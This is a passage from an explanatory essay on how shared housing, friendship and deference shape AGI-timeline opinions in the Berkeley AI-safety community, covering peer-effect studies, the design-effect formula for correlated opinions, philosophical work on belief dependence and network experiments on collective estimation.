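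Not every study finds influence. Wang, Lizardo and Hachen (2020, *Neither influence nor selection*) followed two groups of students at the University of Notre Dame, 196 from 2011 and 483 from 2015, through four surveys, and used phone records to see who called or texted whom. Most students' politics changed little. Neither their contacts' views nor a preference for like-minded contacts seemed to explain the changes, and party loyalty predicted them better. Because the students chose their own contacts, the researchers had to rely on a statistical model with the kind of strong assumptions Shalizi and Thomas warned about. The result is evidence against large effects at Notre Dame but can't exclude small ones.

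### Housemates and couples who chose each other

Adults in Berkeley group houses choose where to live, often with people from their own profession. Many members of Congress lived in a similar way in the first half of the nineteenth century, lodging together in Washington boardinghouses. Earlier researchers had found that these members took cues from their housemates when voting.

Minozzi and Caldeira returned to the question in *Congress and Community* (2021), using records of where members of the House of Representatives lived from 1801 to 1861. Members tended to live with similar colleagues, and those whose politics diverged from their housemates' were more likely to move out. *Living Together Shaped House Votes*, a summary of the study, describes the effect of living together as real but smaller than scholars had believed. A shared house can therefore become more uniform without any resident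 changing their mind, because those who disagree leave. The same may happen in Berkeley if people who tire of arguing with their housemates about AI move out.

John Alford, Peter Hatemi and colleagues studied thousands of American couples and found that spouses resembled each other much more in their politics than in their personalities. The political resemblance came at least partly from whom people chose to marry, rather than from persuasion during the marriage. By analogy, two partners who both work on AI safety may well have met because they already worried about AI.

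Bennington College in Vermont is a well-known case of a community changing its members. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb found that its students in the 1930s, most of whom came from conservative families, became more liberal during their studies. Follow-ups 25 and 50 years later found that most had remained liberal. Moving to Berkeley is more like joining Bennington than like getting one new roommate, because many of the people around a newcomer hold similar views. But the women at Bennington were not randomly assigned there, so some may already have been inclined to change.

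### How far the findings apply to beliefs about AI

These studies make it likely that living together has some effect on opinions about AI, but they don't give a reliable estimate of its size. Students often arrive at university with political loyalties formed in childhood, while someone new to AI safety may never have thought about alignment difficulty, so a housemate could have more effect. But a researcher who has spent years on the subject may hold firmer views than a first-year student, and will already have heard most of a housemate's arguments.

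Random roommates also share housing without most of this community's other ties. They usually aren't colleagues, and they never decide on each other's grants. The studies therefore can't show whether housing, work and funding together have more effect than friendship alone, although the results from Sciences Po and the research on drinking suggest that they do.

Friendship at Sciences Po reduced the typical gap between two people by only about a quarter, though that is a large effect for a single tie. Influence would have to be much stronger, or last many years, to split a mixed group as far apart as the staff of MIRI and OpenAI were in the 2021 survey. Differences in who applied and whom the organisations hired are a more plausible main cause.

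### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have changed their minds in both directions. In 2025 one of the people behind *AI 2027* wrote that he had believed its dates but now gave even odds of AGI by the end of 2028. His timelines had lengthened by about a year over the previous year, and he was relieved because they had not been lengthening from 2020 to 2024. The project's revised forecasting model, published at the end of 2025, gave still later dates, mainly because the group now assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before it could fully automate coding.

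In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again. It cited METR's latest results on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and expected that length to grow faster than it had assumed.

These reasons fit the shared-evidence explanation fairly well. In the averaging models, opinions settle, and a closed group would not reverse direction within months unless new information or arguments reached it. But the group's members are colleagues who build their forecasts on the same model, so two of them moving together is little evidence that both reached the new date independently. The revision at the end of 2025 came from changed assumptions as well as new data, and other people could read the same data and keep their old assumptions.

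If public evidence caused the changes, outside forecasters should have changed their dates too. Metaculus's pooled forecast for "weakly general AI" went from January 2027 in mid-2025 to August 2028 in late July 2026, a delay of about 19 months. The group's dates had also moved later in 2025, so the two shifted in the same direction. Two readings a year apart can't show whether outsiders' dates also shifted earlier during the spring of 2026.

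There are other reasons for caution. A forecast of January 2027 has to move back as that date approaches without the predicted event, whatever else forecasters learn. The Metaculus question also sets a lower bar than the events the AI Futures Project forecasts, and some of the people who answer it have surely read *AI 2027*. The evidence isn't wholly external to the community either, since METR is a Berkeley organisation, and its measure carries most weight with people who trust its methods. Someone who doubts that success on METR's tasks predicts success at ordinary jobs could reasonably keep the same date after seeing the same results.

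A fairer test would compare people who read the same results on the same day. If those with ties to the AI Futures Project changed their views sooner or by more than equally well-informed people without those ties, the ties would have had an effect beyond that of the evidence.

### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, after that summer's security incidents, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The timing suggests that the incidents prompted the letter, since friendships across the companies had existed for years without producing it. Because the signers came from so many companies, one employer's culture is also a less likely explanation.

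Ties may still help explain who signed, because an invitation to sign often comes from a friend, while news of an incident reaches everyone who follows it. Employees who already worried about AI were also more likely to sign, so the signatures don't show what their colleagues thought. Nor does a rise in signatures mean that many people changed their minds. Suppose ten colleagues all privately support a letter. One will sign alone, another will sign once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to nine. All ten sign. If the second colleague instead waits for two signatures, only the first ever signs, though everyone's opinion is the same. An incident that makes a few people braver could therefore produce many signatures without changing many beliefs.

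The list of names isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would need to know when each person signed, who had asked them, and which employees declined. They could then compare people with the same job at the same company who did and didn't have friends among the early signatories. If having such friends made no difference to whether people signed, the incidents and people's existing views would be enough to explain the letter. A comparison with AI companies far from the Bay Area would also help, because their staff read about the same incidents but have fewer ties to the community.

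### Possible natural experiments

Nobody is going to assign AI researchers to group houses by lottery, but some decisions in the community come close enough to be useful.

Training programmes bring newcomers to Berkeley or London for a few months. If a programme assigned some trainees to a city at random, the difference between the two groups' later forecasts would measure the effect of place. Trainees usually go where their mentor is or where they prefer to live, so simply comparing the cities would mix that effect with selection. Programmes could instead compare the later forecasts of applicants who were narrowly accepted with those of applicants who were narrowly rejected. Applications to MATS are rising fast, so there should be plenty of both. This comparison would measure the effect of the whole programme, including its teaching, not of social ties alone.

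By the usual statistical standards, such a study would need roughly $16/d^2$ people in each of two groups to detect a difference of $d$ standard deviations between them. That means 100 people per group for a difference of 0.4 and 400 for a difference of 0.2. One cohort would probably be too small, so researchers would have to ask several cohorts the same questions.

Surveys before and after a move would be cheaper. Suppose people who move to Berkeley shift their median date from 2036 to 2032, while similar people who stay elsewhere shift theirs from 2037 to 2034. The move would then account for at most one of the four years, because the people who stayed elsewhere shifted by three years without moving. Even that year might reflect selection, since people often move when they are already becoming more worried. Several surveys before the move would show whether the movers' forecasts were already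 shortening faster than other people's.

Office membership is less useful, because the Berkeley offices chose their members. Desk assignments within an office would work better. An office could assign desks at random every few months, at almost no cost, and ask members for their forecasts each time. Members could still eat lunch with whomever they liked, so the results would show only the effect of sitting near someone.

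The closure of Lightcone's office was a kind of natural experiment, because it separated people for reasons that had little to do with whether any two of them agreed. If friendship mainly keeps people's opinions from drifting apart, as it did at Sciences Po, pairs who lost touch should have diverged more than pairs who kept seeing each other in another office. Testing this now would require forecasts from before the closure, and the best surviving source is probably the dated predictions that some members left on public forecasting sites.

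## How many independent opinions does the agreement contain?

Until somebody runs studies like these, outsiders have to decide how much weight to give the agreement without knowing how much of it came from social influence. If a government adviser hears that 91 people in the community, the same number as answered the 2022 deference survey, expect AGI by the early 2030s, she could have heard the equivalent of anywhere from one to 91 independent opinions, and statisticians have a formula for the cases in between.

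### The effective number of opinions

Each person's estimate is the true answer plus an error. Suppose the errors all have the same variance, $\sigma^2$, and that $r$ is the average correlation between two people's errors. When the adviser averages $n$ estimates, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\,r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right].$$

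The first term in the left-hand brackets comes from each person's own error, and the second from the $n(n-1)$ ways of pairing one person's error with someone else's. An average of $m$ fully independent estimates would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of opinions:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

The denominator of this fraction is the "design effect", which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work. Survey researchers use it because they learn less from ten interviews in one village than from one interview in each of ten villages.

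| People who agree | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.05$ | $r = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 91 | 91 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 |

However many people agree, the effective number can't exceed $1/r$, which is 20 in the middle column and 5 in the last. Once the adviser has heard 91 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, another 909 like them would add about a fifth of one independent opinion. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such ceilings tend to be "remarkably low".

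Both values of $r$ are assumptions, since nobody has measured $r$ for this community. But even the higher one doesn't require much copying. Suppose a typical person's forecast is off by five years. With $r = 0.2$, the part of the error that everybody shares is typically a little over two years, and the rest is personal. If the adviser wrongly treated the 91 forecasts as independent, she would expect their average to be off by about half a year, but it would typically be off by about 2.3 years.

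She couldn't find $r$ from the forecasts either. A shared error moves every answer by the same amount, so the spread of answers is the same whether the group is right on average or off by three years. Measuring $r$ takes many questions with known answers, and nobody yet knows when AGI will arrive.

*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) studies which strategy gives the best guaranteed result when the correlation between sources is unknown. For a choice between two actions when the world can be in one of two states, one such strategy is to use a single source and ignore the rest. This is very cautious advice, because it guards against the worst possible correlation, which the adviser has no particular reason to expect. Still, it suggests that she should spend more effort on finding one or two good sources than on counting how many people agree.

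The formula also applies to averages and can mislead about votes, whose accuracy depends on how people's answers are linked as well as how strongly. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers a group whose members all copy one common answer with some fixed probability and otherwise answer independently. Suppose 91 people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and they all copy 20% of the time. The correlation between their answers is 0.2, so the formula gives about five opinions, and a majority of five independent people would be right 68% of the time. But the majority of this group is right about 90% of the time, because its members answer independently the other 80% of the time.

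### Shared errors and shared evidence

The formula uses the correlation between people's errors. Even when their errors are unrelated, their answers may agree often because they are often right, and that kind of agreement is a good sign. For example, if two students each get five out of six yes-or-no logic problems right and their mistakes are unrelated, they will give the same answer 72% of the time.

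People who check the same evidence fall between these students and a pair who copy. Suppose a set of test results on new AI models points to the right conclusion 90% of the time, and a careful reader interprets it correctly 80% of the time. If both conclusions seemed equally likely beforehand, one reader's verdict has a 74% chance of being right. A housemate who repeats the verdict leaves that at 74%. A housemate who works through the same results alone and reaches the same verdict raises it to 85%. More readers like that can push it close to 90% but never past it, because if the results are misleading, reading them correctly leads to the wrong conclusion. Unlike a copied verdict, each independent reading that agrees makes it less likely that the evidence was misread, but it doesn't make the evidence more reliable.

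Philosophers have made the same point. In Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut, while one person, Dawn, judges it from how the bird moves its head. Each method is right 90% of the time. If nobody can misapply either method, the millions count for no more than Dawn does. Lahno's *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* (2014) argues that the majority view among equally competent experts who judge independently needn't be authoritative if they all rely on the same good evidence. So if 90 people all extrapolate the same trend in AI abilities, an economist who expects slow change because earlier technologies took decades to spread may deserve much more weight than any one of them.

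People can also make the same errors because they share an interest, even if they don't copy each other. The philosopher Alvin Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove bias. But if a shared interest did bias the results, counting the studies would not reveal it.

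### Does a follower's agreement count?

Goldman discussed the drug studies in *Experts* (2001), an article about how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. He was wary of siding with whichever group had more experts, and gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes.

His argument starts from the standard rule for learning from evidence. An expert's belief supports a claim to the extent that the expert would be more likely to hold it if the claim were true than if it were false. Let $H$ be the claim, $X$ the event that the first expert believes it and $Y$ the event that the second does. Together their beliefs multiply the odds on $H$ by

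$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

A blind follower believes whatever the guru believes, whether or not it is true, so the top and bottom of the second fraction are both 1 and the follower adds no evidence. Goldman points out that the same is true of someone who goes along with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, provided the percentage is the same when the guru is right as when he is wrong. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". So a second believer counts only if they are more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

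Suppose a forecaster is right four times out of five about claims like "AI will automate AI research by 2035", and an adviser starts with even odds. If the forecaster endorses the claim, her probability rises to 80%. Agreement from someone who would repeat the forecaster's view whether or not it were true leaves it at 80%. Agreement from a reader who would accept the forecaster's conclusion 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises her probability to 86%. Agreement from a second forecaster, equally accurate and fully independent, would instead raise it to 94%.

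In *When experts disagree* (2007), Coady rejects Goldman's principle as a general truth. He argues that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the guru and similar examples are unconvincing, and he gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013. As Barnett explains her view, people can depend on someone else's opinion and still exercise judgement by assessing the source's reliability, watching for reasons to doubt it and comparing the result with what they already believe. A student who copies a classmate's exam answer gives an outsider some extra reason to trust it if the student first double-checks the answer or makes sure that the classmate is good at logic.

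Lackey also addresses mindless copying. She argues that a student who would copy anybody is irrational, and so isn't the classmate's equal in the first place. The student's opinion would count for little even if we ignored its dependence on someone else's.

Barnett replies that Lackey's cases depend on whether the agreement was predictable. If an outsider could have been certain in advance that the second person would agree, the agreement adds no evidence. A double-checker who never changes an answer therefore adds nothing, however careful the checking looks. But if the classmate is right five times out of six, and the checker catches half of the mistakes and never changes a correct answer, agreement after the check raises the chance that they are right from 83% to 91%. In the case where the student vouches for the classmate's ability, the vouching is the evidence, and it would be just as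 strong if the student then missed the exam.

Goldman would accept most of this. He wrote that someone adds evidence by hearing an expert's reasons, thinking of objections the expert never considered and finding answers to them. He also thought outsiders could often presume some independence among scientists, because scientists criticise each other. But he wouldn't assume independence by default, since people who work in the same field are so often influenced by the same third person.

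If Nora gives a date for AGI after reading Ajeya Cotra's long report on the subject, how much her opinion adds for the adviser depends on what she would have done if the report had been wrong. If she skimmed it, found it impressive and took the date, she would probably have done the same with an equally impressive report that contained a serious mistake, so her opinion adds almost nothing. If she worked through the steps and might well have noticed a bad one, her opinion adds something, though less than that of a person who had started from different evidence. Lackey would call the careful Nora's dependence autonomous, and Goldman would call her partly independent, but the two descriptions have much the same implications for the adviser.

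Wright (2024) distinguishes two senses of "independent" in *The Value of Independence between Experts*. An expert who is convinced by a colleague's reasoning is still thinking for herself, but her opinion is no longer statistically independent of the colleague's. Wright also points out that such dependence can make a group more reliable, for instance when each of two experts can rule out an alternative that the other couldn't. He argues that the value of independent experts lies in the range of criticisms they can bring to an idea before the group accepts it.

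Barnett imagines someone who asks three reliable friends a question and adopts the most common answer. That person may well be more accurate than any of the three, but their opinion is no use to anyone who already knows what the friends think. The same is true of a well-read member of the Berkeley community who blends the forecasts of several prominent people. The blended forecast may be the best one to act on, but anyone who has already counted the original forecasts should not count it as an additional opinion.

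The other complication is selection. Suppose everyone who reads the arguments for short timelines judges them carefully, and only those who find them convincing move to Berkeley. The adviser could then have predicted that the people she meets there would agree, even though each of them exercised real judgement. She would learn more from the share of all readers who found the arguments convincing.

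### Groups that see each other's estimates

Experiments on groups test whether influence makes the average better or worse, a question the philosophers' examples mostly leave aside. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as its population density, over several rounds. Some students saw the others' estimates between rounds. Their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's answer did not become more accurate. An outsider who looked only at the final round would have seen a confident group in agreement, though its answer was no better than before.

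Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more encouraging result in 2017. They put people into online networks. In some networks, everyone had the same number of contacts and saw the average of those contacts' estimates, and the groups' averages became more accurate. People whose first estimate was good tended to change it less, so they had more influence. In other networks, one person was connected to everybody, and the group moved towards that person's estimate, which helped only when that person was a good guide.

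The shape of the network can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because the Zurich groups had no central person either. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They concluded that the effect depends on the combination of how centralised the influence is and how people's first estimates are distributed. If most people start out wrong in the same direction, talking can make the group's estimate worse. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) describes how people who learn each other's estimates shift towards the common ones, so that a biased crowd clusters more tightly around its mistake.

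Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, worked out mathematically what happens when experts confer once before reporting to a decision-maker who doesn't know they conferred. In his simplest example, three experts start with forecasts of 1, 3 and 5, which average 3. They stand in a line, and each reports the average of their own forecast and their neighbours'. The average of the reports rises to 3.33 if the expert who said 5 is in the middle, because both others hear that forecast, and falls to 2.67 if the expert who said 1 is in the middle. Connected networks distort the average least when everyone has the same number of contacts. Among sparse networks, a star, where everybody listens to one central person, distorts it most.

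Suppose 91 people start with equally good and fully independent estimates. In a star, where everyone else is connected only to one central person, the other 90 each report the average of their own estimate and the central person's, while the central person reports the average of all 91. After this one round, the central person's first estimate has 49% of the weight in the group's average, which is now only as reliable as an average of about four of the original estimates. If the same 91 people stood in a ring and each averaged with two neighbours, their reports would also be correlated, but every starting estimate would keep the same weight and the group's average would be as reliable as before.

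The 2022 survey looks more like a star than a ring, because a handful of names came up far more often than the rest. But respondents probably gave the people they named less than half the weight, and those people disagreed with each other, so four independent opinions is too low an estimate for the community.

### Talking less, learning more slowly

Influence can mislead a group even when its members share only honest results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in 2007 with a computer model of researchers choosing between two methods. They know how well the old method works, but they don't know that the new one is slightly better. In each round, everyone uses the method they currently think is better and shares the result with the people they are connected to.

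If the first few trials of the new method go badly by bad luck and everybody hears about them, everybody may return to the old method, and nobody will collect the results that would correct the mistake. In a sparse network, some researchers hear the bad news late or never, so they keep testing. Zollman found that less connected communities settled on the better method more often but took longer to get there.

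Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that sparse communication helps only in a small part of the model's range, mainly when the problem is hard because the methods are nearly equally good, the trials are small or the researchers are few. Alignment research may be such a case, since it has few researchers and it is hard to tell whether a technique that works on today's models will work on much more capable ones. If a disappointing result in interpretability reached every group in Berkeley within a day and they all dropped the subject, the field might give up on something useful even though nobody had reasoned badly.

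A community that expects powerful AI within a few years may not want to wait longer for a more reliable answer. Zollman also found that researchers with strong initial opinions can help a well-connected community by keeping a second line of research going. But the model is about choosing what to test, so it applies better to research strategy than to forecasts of when AGI will arrive, where a person's opinion doesn't usually determine what evidence turns up.

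### Reporting two numbers

Some members of the community try to keep their independent impressions apart from the views they reach after deferring to others. Sam Clarke argued for doing so in public in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), an Effective Altruism Forum post that invited readers to take the deference survey. Clarke suspected that few of the people who state their timelines have worked them out for themselves, and that people were treating each other's numbers as independent when they all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Members might then think the question was nearly settled because they kept hearing the same answers. Groups of people who talk a lot might converge for no good reason. People also wouldn't notice that they were deferring badly, because they didn't have to say how they deferred.

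Clarke suggests an easy remedy, which is to say where a number comes from. A speaker might say that the number is simply Cotra's, because she seems to have thought about it most. Another might say that they put their own numbers into Cotra's framework after half an hour's thought and got a median of 2030, but don't know whether they accept all its assumptions. From that answer, a listener can tell which part is new. Clarke doesn't want everyone to think alike or to stop deferring, and notes that it may be useful for different groups to work on different assumptions.

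A commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When he asked why, they said many smart people they trusted thought so. He asked some of those people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis and those who believed him turned out to be right about a year later, but the commenter had heard little more than one independent opinion.

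One forecaster who follows the practice gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. They usually state probabilities close to what they would think without deferring, to avoid "deference cascades", in which people defer to views that others formed by deferring. Taking other people's views into account would widen their forecast slightly and move its median slightly later, but would also raise the probability they give to very short timelines. They found it hard to fully separate their own view from other people's, because their own view had formed through conversations with many people.

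Other readers of Clarke's post had the same worry. One wrote that when someone gives technical reasons for thinking AGI is a certain number of years away, the listener may believe the reasons convinced them when they were really an excuse to defer to the speaker. The speaker may also have left out counterarguments. Another reader added that members can go wrong by automatically discounting outsiders, so that a well-known critic's doubts about deep learning leave them more confident than before.

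In reply to a related comment, Clarke wrote that an independent impression can and should take in other people's arguments. So 91 people could report honest independent impressions and still share a large error because they all found the same flawed argument convincing. In the star network, separate reporting would solve the problem completely, because the 90 people would give the estimates they held before they talked to the central person, and the adviser could average 91 independent numbers. In Berkeley, it would remove the part of $r$ that comes from people passing numbers to each other, but not the part that comes from what they have all read and from who chose to live there.
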